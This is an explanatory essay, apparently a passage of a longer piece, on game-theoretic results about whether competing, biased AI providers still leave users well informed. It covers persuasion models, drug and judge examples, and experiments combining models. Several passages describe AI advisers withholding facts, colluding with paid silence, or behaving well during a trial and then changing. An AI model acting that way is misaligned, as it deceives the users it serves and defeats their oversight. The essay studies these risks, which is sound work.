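The defence lawyer's tests built on the prosecutor's, but *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) shows that opposed advisers usually reveal everything even if each has to commission tests independently. Suppose the defence chooses a test that can reduce the odds of guilt by at most a factor of ten. The prosecutor can then choose one that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and only three innocent ones. The odds that an implicated defendant is guilty are 10 to 1, and the defence's test can reduce them only to even, so the judge still convicts all 33. The prosecutor gains from any uncertainty the defence leaves, and the defence can prevent this by revealing everything.

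In this model, a judge with a limited number of options almost always learns enough to choose the best one. Facts that wouldn't change the decision may stay hidden. For example, a politician who would pass the same climate law whether the threat was medium or high may never learn which it is.

Ravindran and Cui find that the advisers generally don't need unlimited freedom in choosing tests, as long as each can repeat one informative test as often as it likes or reveal the facts outright. But if the choice of tests is too narrow, two opposed advisers can both pick nearly useless ones, and the judge learns less than it would from either alone. The results also depend on the advisers' interests being opposed, or nearly so. When advisers agree about some things, adding another adviser or making them disagree more can reduce what the judge learns.

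### Biases that cancel out

AI companies presumably agree about many things, such as wanting a patient to recover. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, therefore assume only that the companies' biases roughly cancel out. Write u(a, y) for the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and U₁(a, y), U₂(a, y) and so on for the value to each provider, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition, which they call approximate market alignment, is that there are weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

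w₁ × U₁(a, y) + w₂ × U₂(a, y) + … + c

is within ε of u(a, y) for every action and every set of facts. No single provider has to share the user's values, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

Suppose a doctor has to prescribe one of two drugs, and each drug's maker offers an AI model that advises on the choice. Each drug is better for half of the patients. The better drug gives an outcome worth 0.6, and the other gives one worth 0.5. Both makers know which drug is better for each patient. To each maker, a prescription is worth the patient's outcome, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes that maker's drug.

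| What the doctor prescribes | Average outcome for patients | Value to maker A | Value to maker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A to everyone | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Drug B to everyone | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| The better drug for each patient | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the two biases average 0.1 whichever drug the doctor prescribes. Adding a constant of −0.1 cancels this average, so the condition holds exactly and ε is 0.

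If maker A were the only adviser and the doctor prescribed drug A by default, A would do best to reveal nothing. When both makers advise, B can raise its payoff from 0.55 to 0.70 by telling the doctor which drug suits each patient. The makers' average payoff is always the patients' outcome plus 0.1. So whenever patients do worse than 0.60, the makers average less than 0.70, and at least one of them would gain by revealing everything.

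### What the user has to be able to do

Collina and colleagues first consider an ideal user who knows how every model behaves, asks the best possible questions, draws the right conclusions and then takes the best action. They assume that a perfectly aligned model, which shares the user's values, could lead this user to the best action. In every Nash equilibrium, where no provider could gain by changing only its own model, the user then does at most 2ε worse than with the perfectly aligned model.

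The proof assumes that any provider could offer what the perfectly aligned model would, which requires every provider to have the same information. A drug maker with no data on its rival's drug couldn't make that offer.

Consulting several biased models isn't enough if each company ignores the others. In an example from Collina and colleagues, 60 of 90 defendants are guilty, and this time the judge acquits when guilt and innocence are equally likely. A prosecutor who expects to be the only adviser reveals nothing, since the judge would convict everyone without advice. A defence lawyer who also expects to be the only adviser designs a test that clears all 30 innocent defendants and 30 of the guilty ones. The judge hears from both lawyers and wrongly acquits 30 people. Convicting everyone would also have led to 30 mistakes. Because the two lawyers' values add up to the judge's, the judge would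 have made no mistakes if each lawyer had taken the other into account.

Another result allows for a less rational user. In each round of conversation, this user honestly tells the models how good each action currently looks. The user then chooses at random, with the probability of each action proportional to

e^(λ × estimated value)

If λ is 10 and two actions look worth 0.6 and 0.5, the user picks the one that looks better 73% of the time. A perfectly aligned model now only has to teach the user roughly what each action is worth. This is possible if the user's own information becomes less useful once the user knows what the model knows, as when both have noisy measurements of the same thing. The user again does nearly as well as possible in every equilibrium, with losses only from ε, imperfect learning and random choice.

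Guaranteeing the user a nearly optimal result can require an enormous amount of conversation. With two actions and an ε of 0, the published formula guarantees a result within 0.2 of the best possible only after more than 10²⁴ rounds. This is a worst-case bound, so real conversations might work much better, but the theorem doesn't prove that they would.

Collina and colleagues' third result is for a user who tries all the models and then uses only the one that works best on average. It requires no assumption about how much a model could teach the user. If the chosen model is more than 2ε worse than a perfectly aligned one, at least one provider would gain by offering the aligned model, and the user would switch to it. In the drug example, if the doctor is using a model that recommends drug A to everyone, maker B can win the doctor over by offering one that always recommends the better drug.

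*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) also considers a judge who picks one adviser, and finds that the judge gets all the benefit of the information if the advisers are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences. Collina and colleagues say this result relies on each adviser having some chance of sharing the judge's preferences exactly, an assumption their own result doesn't need.

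### Ethical judgments, films and opinion polls

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of models can match a person's values better than any single model. In the first test, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the person and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios from 0 to 100. They then had a model reword GPT-4.1-mini's instructions in 100 ways and used each version as a separate, imperfectly aligned provider. In the second test, 100 such versions rated films, and the target was the average rating from real viewers.

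With all 100 versions available, the best weighted average had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single version's on the ethical scenarios and 71% lower on the films. The results were similar when the versions started from six different characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst, or fans of different kinds of film.

A third test used American opinion polls and answers from nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents in each of four surveys, the best combination of models with no negative weights matched the respondents' answers more closely than the best single model did.

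These tests show that useful combinations exist, but they measure average error. The theorems require a combination that is close to the user's values for every action and every set of facts. A combination that matched viewers on most films but was badly wrong about a few could have a low average error and a large ε.

The researchers also simulated providers competing to be the user's only adviser. The simulations used two invented tables of values and one based on film ratings, with up to five or six providers. Each provider began with the policy it would choose if it had no rivals, and the user picked the best. The other providers then took turns looking for a policy that both they and the user preferred to the current one, until none could find one. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

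The user usually did better than the minimum the theory predicts, sometimes exactly matched it, and never did worse. In most cases, adding a second provider improved the user's result considerably. For the film ratings, about a quarter of the groups of providers reached an equilibrium better for the user than the worst equilibrium. The simulated user had no private information and received only one message, so these results don't show how competition works in a long conversation.

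### A bias that every provider shares

Suppose the doctor could also recommend exercise, which would give patients an outcome of 0.75, but only the drug makers know this. Each maker now gains 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes either drug, perhaps because both own shares in the same chain of pharmacies. Each maker therefore gets 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 if the doctor prescribes the better drug, but only 0.75 if the doctor recommends exercise. Neither has any reason to mention exercise, so patients end up with 0.6.

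Any weighted average of the makers' values includes the full 0.2 bias. Even with the best constant, ε is 0.1, so the user could lose up to 0.2. Adding a hundred providers with the same interest wouldn't change this, but adding one that gains 0.2 when the doctor recommends exercise would fix it, because the biases cancel again when that provider gets half the weight.

Collina and colleagues allow for such biases only through ε. They suggest the condition could arise because developers aim for the user's values and miss at random, so that the errors average out over many models. For ten actions and ten possible sets of facts, their formula requires 415 independent models for a 95% chance of bringing ε down to 0.1. Better weights might achieve this with fewer models. However, developers who train on similar data, or who all earn money from advertising, may make the same errors. In the film test,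 the simple average of 100 versions did worse than the best single version, which is hard to explain if the errors were independent and centred on viewers' ratings. Collina and colleagues leave open how to check whether a real market meets the condition.

### Agreements between providers

In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its model alone, but two providers might still gain by changing theirs together. Suppose the doctor is again choosing between the two drugs, and maker A gains 0.4 when the doctor prescribes drug A, while maker B gains 0.1 when the doctor prescribes drug B. The biases still cancel, with a weight of 0.2 on maker A and 0.8 on maker B, so the theorem still applies and the doctor learns which drug is better for each patient. Maker A then gets 0.80 and maker B gets 0.65.

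If both makers kept quiet and the doctor prescribed drug A to everyone, A would get 0.95 and B would get 0.55. A could pay B 0.12 for its silence, leaving both better off, while the patients' average outcome would fall from 0.60 to 0.55. The payment is essential because, when ε is 0, anything that makes the user worse off lowers the weighted average of the providers' payoffs, so at least one provider loses and needs compensation. In the original example, where both makers gained 0.2, even payments couldn't make silence worthwhile for both, because their combined payoff was highest when patients did best.

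Collina and colleagues don't analyse joint agreements. These are even more dangerous when all the providers share a bias, because then nobody needs to be paid to join. If two advisers both reveal everything, neither can change what the judge learns by withholding evidence on its own. As Gentzkow and Kamenica point out, full disclosure can therefore be an equilibrium even if every adviser would prefer to disclose nothing. Those advisers could get the outcome they prefer just by agreeing to withhold their evidence.

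Advisers who take turns may withhold evidence even without agreeing to do so. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's setting, each may stay quiet because revealing one fact would lead the others to reveal more than that adviser wants. Collina and colleagues assume that providers commit to their models at the same time, but real companies release theirs one after another and can respond to each other.

### Users who don't know how a provider behaves

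The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows that the investigation implicates 30 innocent people. If the judge believed it implicated only guilty people, the prosecutor could implicate all 100 defendants and get them all convicted. Similarly, a doctor who takes a drug maker's recommendations at face value can't benefit from knowing that a rival offers a different model.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their users have to know how the models behave and draw the right conclusions from their output. The providers also have to find an equilibrium, and *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) shows that one can be too hard to compute even in simpler settings. Collina and colleagues want future designs to rely less on such implausible abilities.

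Choosing one provider after a trial requires less of the user, who only needs to know how well things turn out with each model. Even that may be impossible to find out when the results of advice take years to appear. A provider could also behave well during the trial and then change its model. The theory excludes this possibility by assuming that providers commit to their models. Collina and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that companies train models at great expense before releasing them, and that the models then retain little information between conversations. They expect the assumption to become less realistic as AI agents retain more and change over time.

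A provider usually serves many people with different values. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds that if providers can tailor their models to each user, a weaker version of the condition ensures that every user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned model. If each provider must offer everyone the same anonymous model, this weaker condition also permits equilibria in which users learn nothing useful, and protecting every user requires a stronger one. But tailoring makes it harder for users to learn from each other's experience how a provider's model behaves.
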